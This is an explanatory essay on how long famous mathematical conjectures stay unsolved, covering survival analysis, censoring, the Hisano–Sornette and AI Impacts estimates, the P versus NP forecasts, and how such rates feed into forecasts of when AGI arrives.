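# How long famous mathematical conjectures stay unsolved, and what that says about when AGI arrives

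## Why use solved conjectures to judge how long a hard problem will take?

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that mathematicians believe or suspect is true but nobody has proved or disproved. It can stay open for anywhere from a few years to centuries. Since about 2010, several researchers have collected the dates on which mathematicians posed and settled well-known conjectures. From these dates, they estimated that a famous conjecture that is still open has roughly a 0.6% to 1% chance of being settled in any given year.

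*Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, uses the rate at which mathematical conjectures are solved as one of four guides to how hard it is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is, roughly, software that can do any intellectual work a person can. Whether using the rate this way is reasonable depends partly on how good the figures are and partly on whether building AGI is anything like proving a theorem.

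### What counts as resolving a conjecture

The obvious way to resolve a conjecture is to prove it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about where a function now called the Riemann zeta function equals zero. It matters because it determines how closely one can estimate the number of primes below a given size. The hypothesis stayed open for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with the AI model Claude, released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that volunteers needed about a day to confirm that the proof was valid and that it proved the right statement.

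A conjecture can also turn out to be false, and then a single exception is enough. In 1778 Leonhard Euler put forward a claim about sums of powers: to make a fifth power by adding up other fifth powers of positive whole numbers, one needs at least five of them, and likewise at least four for fourth powers, and so on. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, reported a computer search that had found four fifth powers adding up to a fifth:

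27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides of the equation equal 61,917,364,224. This equation disproved a conjecture that had stood for 188 years, and it counts as a resolution just as much as Alpöge's 17 million lines do. A forecaster wants to know how long a question stays open, so it doesn't matter whether the conjecture turns out to be true or false.

More rarely, a conjecture is resolved by a proof that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed this between them for the continuum hypothesis, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Such a proof counts as a resolution because nobody can get a better answer from those axioms.

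No amount of supporting evidence proves a conjecture. Nobody found an exception to Euler's claim for almost two centuries, yet it was false. The version for fourth powers is also false, but the first exception found involves numbers in the millions, far too large for a search by hand.

### Forecasting from past cases

People estimating how long a project will take usually consider its steps, the people available, and the likely obstacles. Psychologists call this the inside view. Taking the outside view means ignoring nearly all of those details and basing the estimate on how long similar projects took. Those past projects are called the reference class.

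*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows how much a forecast based on a plan can differ from one based on similar projects. Kahneman was on a team writing a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how many months the work still needed, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done from the same stage. He said about 40% had given up, and he could recall none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The expert had known how other teams had done when he wrote down his own guess, but he didn't use that knowledge because he was thinking about the plan.

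In Flyvbjerg's method, the forecaster picks a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a real comparison, finds the spread of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within that spread. His main evidence is that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than their planners had forecast, and that cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years. If poor data were to blame, we would expect the errors to fall on both sides of zero and to shrink as the data improved. They did neither, so Flyvbjerg blames optimism and, where money is at stake, deliberate understatement, and he uses past outcomes to correct for both.

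That is good evidence about railways but weaker evidence about inventions. Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing the class is harder where precedents are scarce, and gives new and unfamiliar technologies as his example. A more general difficulty, which philosophers call the reference class problem, is that any case belongs to many classes. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture, a conjecture in number theory, and one of the 23 problems that David Hilbert listed for the twentieth century. There is no reason to expect the same rate of success in all three groups, and the statistics don't determine which one to use.

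### Why forecasters turned to conjectures

It is hard to measure how long technologies took to develop, even though they are the natural reference class for very hard intellectual goals. The start of work on powered flight could be dated to the fifteenth century, when Leonardo drew his flying machines, or to the nineteenth. The end date is often just as unclear, since a technology tends to work badly for years before it works well.

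Conjectures have a much clearer endpoint. The statement is fixed in advance, and mathematicians can nearly always agree on whether an argument proves it. The checking of Alpöge's proof is an extreme example. The Lean and Mathlib communities took a version of the Riemann hypothesis that specialists had already vetted, and used two independent programs to confirm that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly that statement. Most of the things engineers try to build have no comparable test.

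The dates are usually on record too, because mathematicians care about priority and publish accordingly. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, list conjectures proved since 1960 with the year of each conjecture and the year of its proof. The four earliest entries give an idea of the range:

| Conjecture | Posed | Proved | Years open |
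|---|---|---|---|
| Burnside conjecture (algebra) | 1902 | 1962 | 60 |
| Heawood conjecture (map colouring) | 1890 | 1968 | 78 |
| Adams conjecture (topology) | 1963 | 1971 | 8 |
| Weil conjectures (counting solutions of equations) | 1949 | 1973 | 24 |

Even here there is some room for judgement. The Weil conjectures had several parts, and Bernard Dwork had proved one by 1960, but the table gives the year Pierre Deligne proved the last and hardest.

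Finally, there are many conjectures to study. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) started from a Wikipedia list of about 160. They could not establish dates for 16. Of the remaining 144, 60 had been resolved and 84 were still open. Davidson's list of ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build has only 11 entries, with a median of 75 years to completion. It includes only successes, so he had to adjust for the missing failures. A list of conjectures can include the ones not yet resolved because they remain in the literature under their own names, whereas abandoned engineering efforts tend to be forgotten.

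The main reason to use conjectures is the data, which Davidson thought was better than the data for any of his other three reference classes. But he also thought conjectures were the least informative of the four about AGI.

### Survival curves, half-lives and censoring

The statistical methods come from medicine, where researchers follow patients from diagnosis until death or relapse. A conjecture's time to resolution is the number of years from when someone poses it to when someone resolves it.

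The annual resolution probability is the chance that a conjecture still open at the start of a year gets resolved during that year. If 200 conjectures are open on New Year's Day and mathematicians settle two of them by the end of December, that year's probability is 1%. A survival curve plots the share of conjectures still open against the number of years since they were posed. Every conjecture starts at year zero, whether it was posed in 1800 or 1950, so the curve starts at 100% and falls only as conjectures are resolved. The half-life is the age at which the curve reaches 50%.

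Open conjectures make the curve harder to draw because we know only the minimum time they will take to resolve. The computer scientist Stephen Cook precisely stated the P versus NP problem in 1971. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It is still open in 2026, so its time to resolution is at least 55 years. Statisticians call such a case censored. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, treats censoring as the main reason survival data need their own methods.

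An estimate of how long conjectures take to resolve should treat the 55 years that P versus NP has been open as a minimum. Leaving out open conjectures makes the estimate too short. The four conjectures in the table above took 42.5 years on average, but the table includes only proved conjectures, so P versus NP could not have appeared in it however long it stayed open. Counting each open conjecture as if it were resolved today also makes the estimate too short, because it replaces an unknown time with the smallest value it could have.

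### The memoryless model

Getting a single yearly rate from a survival curve requires an assumption about how a conjecture's chance of being resolved changes as it ages. The simplest assumption is that the chance stays the same, so a conjecture that has been open for two centuries is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. This is the memoryless model. Physicists also use it for radioactive decay, which is where the term "half-life" comes from.

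Write h for the yearly rate. Clark and colleagues give the general rule that connects rates with survival: add up the rate over all the years until time t, and the total equals minus the natural logarithm of the share surviving. If the rate is always h, the total is simply ht, and so

share still open after t years = e^(−ht)

The half-life is the value of t that makes this share one half. Since the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693,

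half-life = 0.693/h

The mean time to resolution is 1/h, for the same reason that a die takes six throws on average to show a six.

Take a rate of 1% a year, so that h = 0.01. The half-life is 69 years and the mean is 100. The mean is larger because a few conjectures last a very long time and pull it up: 37% of them are still open after 100 years, and about 5% after 300. And since the model has no memory, those that reach 300 years can expect to wait another 100 on average, exactly as they could at the beginning. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate, and the chance of resolution within one year is 1 − e^(−h), or 0.995% here. At rates this low the difference is of no importance.)

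A half-life can also be converted into a yearly rate. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a study for the research group AI Impacts, reports a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to the 1/170 a year that Davidson used.

| Yearly rate | Half-life | Mean | Still open after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59% (about 1/170) | 117 years | 169 years | 55% |
| 1% | 69 years | 100 years | 37% |
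| 2% | 35 years | 50 years | 14% |

With a half-life of 117 years, about 6% of conjectures are solved within ten years and 45% within a hundred, so a long half-life does not rule out an early solution.

The rate may also change over time. Clark and colleagues describe medical cases in which the risk of death falls with time, as for patients recovering from surgery, or rises, as for patients with leukaemia. A conjecture's chance of being solved could likewise rise with age as mathematicians develop better tools, or the average chance could fall because the easy problems are solved early. The average can fall even if the rate for each problem stays constant. If half of all conjectures are fairly easy, with a rate of 5% a year, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.5%, the average rate starts at 2.75%. After 50 years, mathematicians have solved more than nine tenths of the easy ones, most of those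 left are hard, and the average rate for the remaining problems is about 0.9%. A forecaster who applied the starting rate to a problem that old would overestimate the average rate by a factor of about three.

### Carrying the rate over to AGI

Davidson defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can match any human at virtually any cognitive task without costing more than the human would. The field of AI is usually dated to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, and building AGI was one of the field's central aims from the start.

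A forecaster needs a starting estimate of how hard AGI is to develop, which later years of failure and progress can then revise. Conjectures offer one because mathematicians also pursued a definite intellectual goal without knowing how to reach it. Davidson used the rate at which conjectures were solved to help set his first-trial probability, the chance of success he gave to the first year of AI research.

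## What did the first studies find, and how did their forecast for P versus NP fare?

In December 2010, the magazine *New Scientist* published a forecast by Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland that gave mathematicians roughly a 50% chance of solving P versus NP by 2024. Arbesman and Courtland based the forecast on how long 18 solved mathematical problems had taken to solve, and used no special knowledge of P versus NP.

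According to Hisano and Sornette, who repeated the exercise with more data, Arbesman and Courtland drew a curve showing what share of the 18 problems mathematicians had solved within any given number of years. Cook stated P versus NP in 1971, 53 years before 2024, so a forecast of 50% by 2024 suggests that about half of the 18 had taken 53 years or less.

Readers objected on two grounds. A commenter on the magazine's website complained that the method "looked only at problems that actually were solved". Leaving out the open ones made the forecast too optimistic. D. Bolton argued, in a reply the magazine printed in February 2011, that the method assumes a stationary process, one whose rates do not change over time. There are far more mathematicians now than in 1850, and they have computers and more theory to draw on. If that has sped up their work, past waiting times overstate future ones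 and the forecast was too pessimistic. The two errors could partly cancel, but 18 problems were too few to show by how much.

### A longer list, with the open problems left in

Hisano and Sornette set out to test both objections. Their list of 144 conjectures from Wikipedia included 84 that were still open in January 2012, so they weren't counting only successes. To address stationarity, they counted how many of the conjectures dated from each period.

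Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures grew by about 2% a year between 1850 and 2000, enough to triple every 55 years. World population grew by about 1.8% a year over a similar period. They used population as a rough stand-in for the number of mathematicians, though they conceded that it probably understates that number. They picture a growing profession in which each member poses conjectures at a steady pace.

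This growth distorts the waiting times even if conjectures have not become any easier or harder to solve. Hisano and Sornette show why by deriving how many conjectures with a given resolution time will appear on a list of solved ones (their equation 12). Let a be the yearly growth in the rate at which people pose conjectures, here 0.02, and let τ be the number of years a conjecture takes to resolve. Let f(τ) be the true distribution of those times, meaning the share of all conjectures that take τ years.

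1. Suppose that mathematicians solve a conjecture in year t after it has been open for τ years. Someone must have posed it in year t − τ.
2. Since posing grows exponentially, the number posed in that year was r₀e^(a(t−τ)), where r₀ sets the scale. This equals r₀e^(at) × e^(−aτ).
3. A share f(τ) of them take exactly τ years, so the number solved in year t after a wait of τ is r₀e^(at) × e^(−aτ) × f(τ).
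4. Adding up over all years t until the present changes only the factor r₀e^(at). Its total is a constant, C.

The result is

number of solved conjectures that took τ years = C × e^(−aτ) × f(τ)

The list therefore shows the true distribution of waiting times multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the wait gets longer. Suppose half of all conjectures took 10 years to solve and the other half took 110. Among those solved in any one year, the slow ones were posed a century before the quick ones, when people were posing only about a seventh as many conjectures. A list of solved conjectures would then contain about seven quick ones for every slow one, although the two kinds are equally common.

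The effect is easy to calculate for the memoryless model. If every conjecture has a 1% chance of being resolved each year, the distribution of true solution times falls off as e^(−0.01τ). If the number of conjectures posed each year also grows by 2% annually, the distribution for solved conjectures falls off as e^(−0.03τ). Their average solution time is then 33 years, although the true average is 100. Estimating the rate from solved problems alone, as Arbesman and Courtland did, would make it three times too high in this case.

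The same factor applies to the ages of open conjectures, because there are fewer old ones to begin with. Hisano and Sornette therefore expected both the solved times and the open ages to fall off at least as fast as e^(−0.02τ), but only the solved times did. They concluded that many conjectures with intermediate waits were missing from Wikipedia's list, and they dropped every case under 20 years, hoping for a more complete sample. That left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones, and both groups lay close to the 2% curve, apart from the four longest times.

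Hisano and Sornette took the agreement between the two groups as support for a constant rate. The solved times follow e^(−aτ) × f(τ), where f(τ) is the true distribution of solution times, and the open ages follow e^(−aτ) multiplied by the share of conjectures that survive to age τ. These curves have the same shape only if the number solved at each age is a fixed fraction of the number still open at that age, as the memoryless model assumes. But growth in the posing of conjectures would produce the curve that both groups followed by itself, so f(τ) had hardly any visible effect on the data. As Hisano and Sornette write in their abstract, growth "essentially hides the true distribution".

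### Four curves that fit equally well

To estimate the rate, Hisano and Sornette simulated how conjectures are posed and solved. They generated artificial conjectures, with the number posed growing 2% each year, and drew a time to resolution for each from a chosen distribution. They then adjusted the distribution until the artificial list resembled the real one, including its ratio of 42 solved to 80 open.

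Hisano and Sornette tried four families of distribution. In the exponential, the chance of a solution in a given year doesn't depend on how long the conjecture has been open. In the lognormal, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The inverse Gaussian describes how long a randomly drifting quantity takes to reach a fixed level, and the Burr type III allows for a very long tail. The differences in fit were too small to matter, so they chose the exponential because it was the simplest. Its best-fitting rate was 0.01 a year.

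Although the four curves fit about equally well, they have very different consequences for an old conjecture. The following figures come from putting the parameters that Hisano and Sornette published into the standard formulas:

| Fitted curve | Half-life | Mean | Yearly chance at age 50 | Yearly chance at age 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 years | 100 years | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Lognormal | 67 years | 137 years | 1.1% | 0.6% |
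| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 72 years | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Burr type III | 15 years | infinite | 0.8% | 0.2% |

At age 200 the yearly chance of a solution ranges from 0.2% to 2.1%, a factor of ten. The Burr curve has such a long tail that its mean is infinite. So when Hisano and Sornette write that they "cannot really reject" the 1% model, they mean only that the data are too thin to rule out that model, and this is also true of models in which a conjecture's yearly chance of being solved steadily falls.

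The 1% also depends on the decision to drop the short times. A little arithmetic shows how. In the memoryless model, mathematicians solve a fraction h of the open conjectures each year. If the number of open conjectures grows by 2% a year, so does the number of solutions, and the running total of anything that grows at 2% a year is about 50 times its current yearly amount. The total solved is therefore 50 × h × the number open, which gives

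h = 0.02 × (number solved / number open)

With 42 solved and 80 open conjectures, h is 1.05%, which agrees with the simulation, compared with 1.43% for the original 60 and 84. Removing the cases under 20 years took out 18 solved conjectures but only 4 open ones. If the model were right and the list complete, it would have removed both in the same proportion and left h unchanged. Either mathematicians solve conjectures much faster in the first two decades, or a young conjecture seldom gets onto Wikipedia's list until someone has solved it.

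Hisano and Sornette judged that there was "too little data and constraints, to allow for a meaningful conclusion", and they titled the 2014 journal version *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*. Its 1% estimate is best read as an order of magnitude. An average rate of 10% or 0.1% for famous conjectures would be surprising, but the study has too little data to distinguish 1% from 1.5%.

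### The 41% forecast

Despite that verdict, Hisano and Sornette returned at the end to the question that had prompted their study, and estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They called the earlier estimate of 50% "rather optimistic" but of the right order of magnitude.

The figure looks much too high for a model with a 1% yearly rate. They wrote in 2012, when there were 12 years to go. They say that they combined the 1% rate with the growth in the number of mathematicians, but they do not show the calculation. One simple sum gives exactly their answer:

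1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 1 − e^(−0.53) = 41%

The 53 years run from 1971 to 2024. If this reconstruction is right, 41% is the chance that a newly posed problem gets solved within its first 53 years. By 2012, though, P versus NP had already been open for 41 of those years, and the forecast should have taken that into account. In the memoryless model past failures don't change the outlook, so only the 12 remaining years count:

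1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) = 1 − e^(−0.12) = 11%

Growth in the number of mathematicians could in principle make up the difference, but it would have to be very large. To reach 41% in 12 years, the yearly rate of solution would have to average 4.4%, more than four times the fitted rate. Arbesman and Courtland's 50% probably has the same flaw, since the value of a curve at 53 years is also the chance of a solution for a problem that nobody has yet tried to solve.

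P versus NP was not solved in 2024, and it was still open on 3 December 2026, when *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reviewed its status.

This outcome is weak evidence for or against any of the forecasts. An event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time, and an event with an 11% chance, as in the corrected forecast, fails to happen 89% of the time. Someone who had thought these two forecasts equally credible beforehand should now put about 64% on the lower one, a modest shift. The 11% forecast is preferable to the 41% one because it uses the right number of years, and this would be true even if someone had solved the problem in 2023. A stronger test of the 1% rate would follow all 84 conjectures that were open in 2012. At that rate, mathematicians should have resolved nine or ten of them by 2024.

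### What the experts expected

Experts on P versus NP have also given dates. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his colleagues three times, and received 100 replies in 2002, 152 in 2012 and 124 in 2019, according to *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!* (2019), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow.

Gasarch reported the first poll as a guest in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 36*. Of the 79 people who answered the timing question, 17 wrongly expected a resolution before 2020, and about half expected one before 2040. A base rate of 1% a year, starting in 2002, gives a 16% chance by 2020 and 32% by 2040. The comparison is loose, because the spread of many people's best guesses differs from one person's probabilities. Still, the experts as a group were somewhat more optimistic than the base rate implies.

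Some respondents declined to predict a date. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, replied to the second poll in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll* and doubted that anyone could. Gasarch's own record on another problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, gives some support to that view. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain puzzles. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in 2006 he predicted a proof by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 he predicted one by 2026, which was right. At the start of 2026 he moved the date to 2046, expecting a wait of 10 to 20 years, and the proof arrived about seven months later.

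At the end of 2026, experts with the same evidence disagreed just as widely about P versus NP. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had posed in 1979. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. For every way of choosing one number from each row and column, one multiplies the chosen numbers together, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The determinant, which students meet in linear algebra, is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products, and it can be computed quickly. The new proofs show that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent quickly. Many researchers had regarded the conjecture as an easier problem to solve before P versus NP.

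Fortnow thinks the warm-up helps very little. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), he explains that calculations built from addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computing, which works with true and false. For example, it is easy to test whether a formula built from additions and multiplications is always zero by putting in random numbers, but testing whether any input makes a logical formula true is as hard as anything in NP. A proof about arithmetic therefore need not carry over to logic. Nine days later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he repeated his long-held belief that he will not see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime "by man or machine". Such a proof must show that every possible fast algorithm fails, and he sees no good approach to that. One reader answered that the Kepler conjecture, on the densest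 way to stack spheres, must once have looked hopeless for the same reason. A proof had to show that no possible arrangement was denser, and mathematicians eventually found such a proof.

Within a day, Aaronson changed his mind about how close a proof of P ≠ NP was. On 24 November, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% and said he had no idea whether a proof would take a day or a year. That evening OpenAI released a proof that no method can multiply two n × n matrices in fewer than about n^2.25 steps, a speed that a known method already reached. Aaronson had never expected such a result to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. In his next post, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof "is not far".

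Fortnow and Aaronson both take the inside view, but they disagree about how much a proof about one kind of computation helps with another. The record of past conjectures can't settle that question. It implies about a 10% chance that P versus NP will be resolved in the next ten years, which is well below what Aaronson's remark suggests and above what Fortnow's does.

### Does the chance depend on a conjecture's age?

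The 10% estimate assumes that the 55 years P versus NP has already been open don't affect its chance of being solved. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan, who write a blog on complexity theory, questioned that assumption in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), which compared the 1% model with a forecasting method that uses only the problem's age.

It comes from the Doomsday Argument, which philosophers usually apply to the survival of humanity. Suppose you come across something at a random moment in its life. There is a 75% chance that the moment does not fall in the last quarter of that life. If the thing has existed for t years and is not in its last quarter, it will last at least another t/3 years. The same reasoning gives a general formula:

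chance of lasting at least x more years = t / (t + x)

Lipton and Regan applied this formula to P versus NP in 2019. They dated the problem from Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann, so it was 63 years old. The formula gave a 50% chance that the solution would come between 2040 and 2208.

They then looked for the age at which this reasoning collides with the 1% model, and found it at 87 years. Reasoning from age gives an 87-year-old conjecture a 75% chance of lasting another 29 years. The 1% model gives 0.99²⁹, or 74.7%. The gap is tiny at that point, but it widens steadily:

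| Age now | Further years | Chance of lasting that long, from age alone | Chance at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 75% | 90.4% |
| 87 | 29 | 75% | 74.7% |
| 150 | 50 | 75% | 60.5% |
| 300 | 100 | 75% | 36.6% |

For young conjectures the disagreement runs the other way, and age alone makes an early solution more likely than the 1% model does.

Lipton and Regan also tried a rate of 2%, which moves the collision down to 43 years, an age P versus NP had already passed. This seems to be why Regan said, in *our thoughts on pnp* (2020), that the problem was leaving the range in which data on other conjectures can predict anything. But the 2% curve in Hisano and Sornette's graph shows the effect of growth in the posing of conjectures, not a rate at which mathematicians solve them. With the 1% that Hisano and Sornette did fit, P versus NP will not reach the collision until 2058, or 2043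 if one counts from Gödel's letter. Another post on Lipton and Regan's blog, *favorite theorems of the next ten years* (2021), nevertheless predicts a solution in 2032, give or take ten years.

Reasoning from a problem's age is weak because it assumes that we encounter the problem at a random moment. Regan first heard of P versus NP in 1979, when it was eight years old, counting from Cook's paper. The formula would have made him 75% confident of a solution by 2003. Lipton heard of it within months of the paper and would have expected a solution almost at once. People in the field hear about a problem early, so the moment is far from random. Lipton and Regan accept this, but point out that the 1% model at least rests on data.

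The strict memoryless model also fits the data poorly. Lipton and Regan mention the honeycomb conjecture, which holds that a grid of regular hexagons divides a plane into cells of equal area with the least total perimeter. It was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At 1% a year, the chance of a conjecture staying open for over 2,000 years is less than one in 500 million. Either some conjectures have a much lower rate than others, or hardly anyone was working on the honeycomb conjecture for most of those centuries.

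If rates differ between conjectures, the average chance falls with age, because mathematicians solve the easy problems first. Suppose that a group of conjectures posed in the same year has an average rate of 1%, with many of them close to zero and a few at several per cent. To be exact, let the rates themselves follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01. A conjecture with rate h has a chance e^(−ht) of still being open after t years. Averaging this over the whole group gives

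share still open after t years = 100 / (100 + t)

and the average yearly rate among the survivors is 1 / (100 + t). It starts at 1%, falls to 0.5% after a century and reaches 0.25% after three.

This mixture also explains the conflict that Lipton and Regan found. For a conjecture of age t drawn from the group, the chance of lasting another x years is (100 + t) / (100 + t + x), which is the Doomsday Argument's formula with 100 years added to the age. The extra 100 years represent what we can infer about a new conjecture from the record of others. They matter most when a conjecture is young, and the answer is then close to that of the memoryless 1% model. Once a conjecture is several centuries old, its own survival is better evidence of how hard it is, and the answer moves towards the one from age alone. At 300 years, the mixture gives an 80% chance of lasting another century, against 75% from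 age alone and 37% from the 1% model. Real conjectures lie somewhere between the 1% model, which treats the difficulty of every conjecture as known and equal, and the Doomsday Argument, which treats it as completely unknown.

One would like to look for this decline in the data, but growth in the number of mathematicians can hide it. Take the same group of conjectures, and suppose that the number of people working on them grows by 1% a year and that each problem's rate rises in proportion. After t years the group has received as much work as it would have received in 100 × (e^(0.01t) − 1) years at the original level. Putting that amount in place of t in the formula for the mixture gives

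share still open after t years = 100 / (100 + 100 × (e^(0.01t) − 1)) = e^(−0.01t)

This is exactly the curve of the memoryless model with a rate of 1%, because the workforce grows just fast enough to compensate for the remaining problems getting harder on average. If the workforce grew by 2% a year, the average rate would rise with age, from 1% towards 2%.

A conjecture's age may therefore matter even if the historical rate is constant. This affects forecasts when the number of mathematicians starts growing faster or slower. If that number stopped growing in this example, the average rate for the conjectures still open would fall from 1% to 0.5% over the following century.

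## How did AI Impacts arrive at a half-life of 117 years?

Mathematicians have posed more conjectures each year, which made it very hard for Hisano and Sornette to estimate how long a typical one takes to resolve. AI Impacts had similar data but avoided most of this problem by comparing each conjecture only with others that had reached the same age. In 2014 the group collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed each one and when they resolved it, if they had. In 2020 it rechecked the list and marked any conjecture whose status had changed. Bergal reports that an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely, and she rounds this to "about 100 years" in her summary.

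The 2020 update probably made little difference, because with a half-life of 117 years, mathematicians resolve only about 3.5% of open conjectures in six years, or roughly three out of 80. Bergal listed the conjectures in a linked spreadsheet but did not give their number in her article, so the precision of the 117-year estimate is hard to judge.

### Drawing the survival curve

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is named after the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, who published it in 1958. It builds a survival curve as follows:

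1. Put the resolved conjectures in order of the age at which mathematicians resolved them.
2. For each of those ages, count the conjectures on the list that reached it while still open. A conjecture that is open today belongs in the count up to its present age and then drops out.
3. Work out what fraction of that group stayed open. If mathematicians resolved one of six, the fraction is 5/6.
4. Multiply together the fractions for all ages up to t. The product is the estimated share still open after t years.

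Seven famous problems, as they stood at the end of 2020, are enough to show how this works. Mathematicians had proved four of them:

- The Poincaré conjecture, which says how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere from the loops one can draw in it, took 99 years (1904 to 2003).
- The four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ, took 124 years (1852 to 1976).
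- Fermat's last theorem, that no two cubes of positive whole numbers add up to a cube, and likewise for all higher powers, took 357 years (1637 to 1994).
- The Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres took 387 years (1611 to 1998).

The other three were open. P versus NP was 49 years old, and the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was 161. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, was 278. It dates from a letter Christian Goldbach wrote to Euler on 7 June 1742, according to *Although I Cannot Prove it…*, an article in MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics.

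| Age in years | Event | Open just before | Share still open afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | P versus NP drops out, unresolved | 7 | 1 |
| 99 | Proof of the Poincaré conjecture | 6 | 5/6 |
| 124 | Proof of the four-colour theorem | 5 | 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3 |
| 161 | Riemann hypothesis drops out, unresolved | 4 | 2/3 |
| 278 | Goldbach's conjecture drops out, unresolved | 3 | 2/3 |
| 357 | Proof of Fermat's last theorem | 2 | 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 |
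| 387 | Proof of the Kepler conjecture | 1 | 0 |

The curve stays level when an open conjecture drops out of the count, but the next fall is larger because fewer conjectures remain. Fermat's last theorem was one of only two left at age 357, so its proof halves the curve's height.

The curve first reaches 50% or less at 357 years, so that is the half-life. Without the three open problems, the curve for the four solved ones would step down through 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the half-life would be 124 years, almost two thirds shorter.

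The four solved problems took 242 years on average. Including the three open ones as if mathematicians had resolved them at the end of 2020 lowers the average to 208 years, which is certainly too short.

A better method is to treat each year that a conjecture spends open as one attempt, like one throw of a die. The seven problems were open for 1,455 years between them, and four of those years ended in success. That is a rate of 4/1,455, or 0.27% a year, and under the memoryless model it implies a mean of 364 years. The three open problems account for 488 of the 1,455 years, and those were all years of failure. Leaving them out removes failures and no successes, so the problems look easier than they are. (These seven are among the hardest and most famous problems in mathematics, so 364 years is not an estimate for conjectures in general.)

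### Growth and the Kaplan–Meier curve

The method also works when the number of conjectures grows over time. Suppose again that half of all conjectures take 10 years to resolve and half take 110. A list of solved conjectures then contains far too many quick ones. The Kaplan–Meier curve also counts the slow ones, as conjectures that were still open at age 10. Half of each year's conjectures are resolved at that age, so the curve falls to 50% there regardless of how many conjectures were made each year.

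This works only if the conjectures that drop out have the same prospects as those that remain. P versus NP dropped out at 49 years because Cook stated it in 1971, and using the estimator means assuming that it will fare at later ages as problems from 1611 or 1859 did. Medical researchers make the same assumption about patients who joined a trial late, but it is safer for them because their patients usually join within a few years of one another. The right-hand end of a curve for conjectures comes entirely from problems that are centuries old.

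### From 117 years to 1 in 170

Under the memoryless model, a half-life of 117 years means a yearly rate of 0.693/117, which is 0.59%, or about 1 in 169. Davidson rounded this to 1/170 in his report for Open Philanthropy, where he described the conjectures as "not explicitly selected for difficulty".

The rounded half-life of "about 100 years" would have given a 0.69% chance of a solution each year, or 1 in 144. It can also make AI Impacts' result look the same as Hisano and Sornette's 100 years, which is a mean wait. Hisano and Sornette's mean of 100 years corresponds to a half-life of 69 years, while AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years corresponds to a mean of 169.

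### Fitting a straight line to the logarithm

A Kaplan–Meier curve falls in steps, so getting a single rate from it requires fitting a smooth curve. AI Impacts did this with the spreadsheet function LOGEST. In the memoryless model, the share still open at age t is e^(−ht). Its natural logarithm is −ht, so a graph of the logarithm against age is a straight line that falls by h each year. LOGEST takes the logarithm of every point and finds the line with the smallest total squared error.

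The last point on AI Impacts' curve was at 750 years, where the share still open was zero. Zero has no logarithm, so LOGEST could not use the point and AI Impacts left it out. Bergal judged from the graph that the point still fitted the exponential reasonably well. With a half-life of 117 years, 1.2% of conjectures would still be open after 750 years, which would be hard to tell from zero on an ordinary graph.

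On a logarithmic scale, how one treats the zero makes a large difference, as the seven problems show. A line through the starting point and the three steps before zero gives a half-life of 220 years. The last step, at 387 years, has to be left out for the same reason as AI Impacts' point at 750. Replacing the zero with 1/6, halfway between the last two steps, would lower the half-life to 166 years, and replacing it with 1% would lower it to 78. With a longer list the choice would matter much less, since each point would have less influence, but it would still affect the fit.

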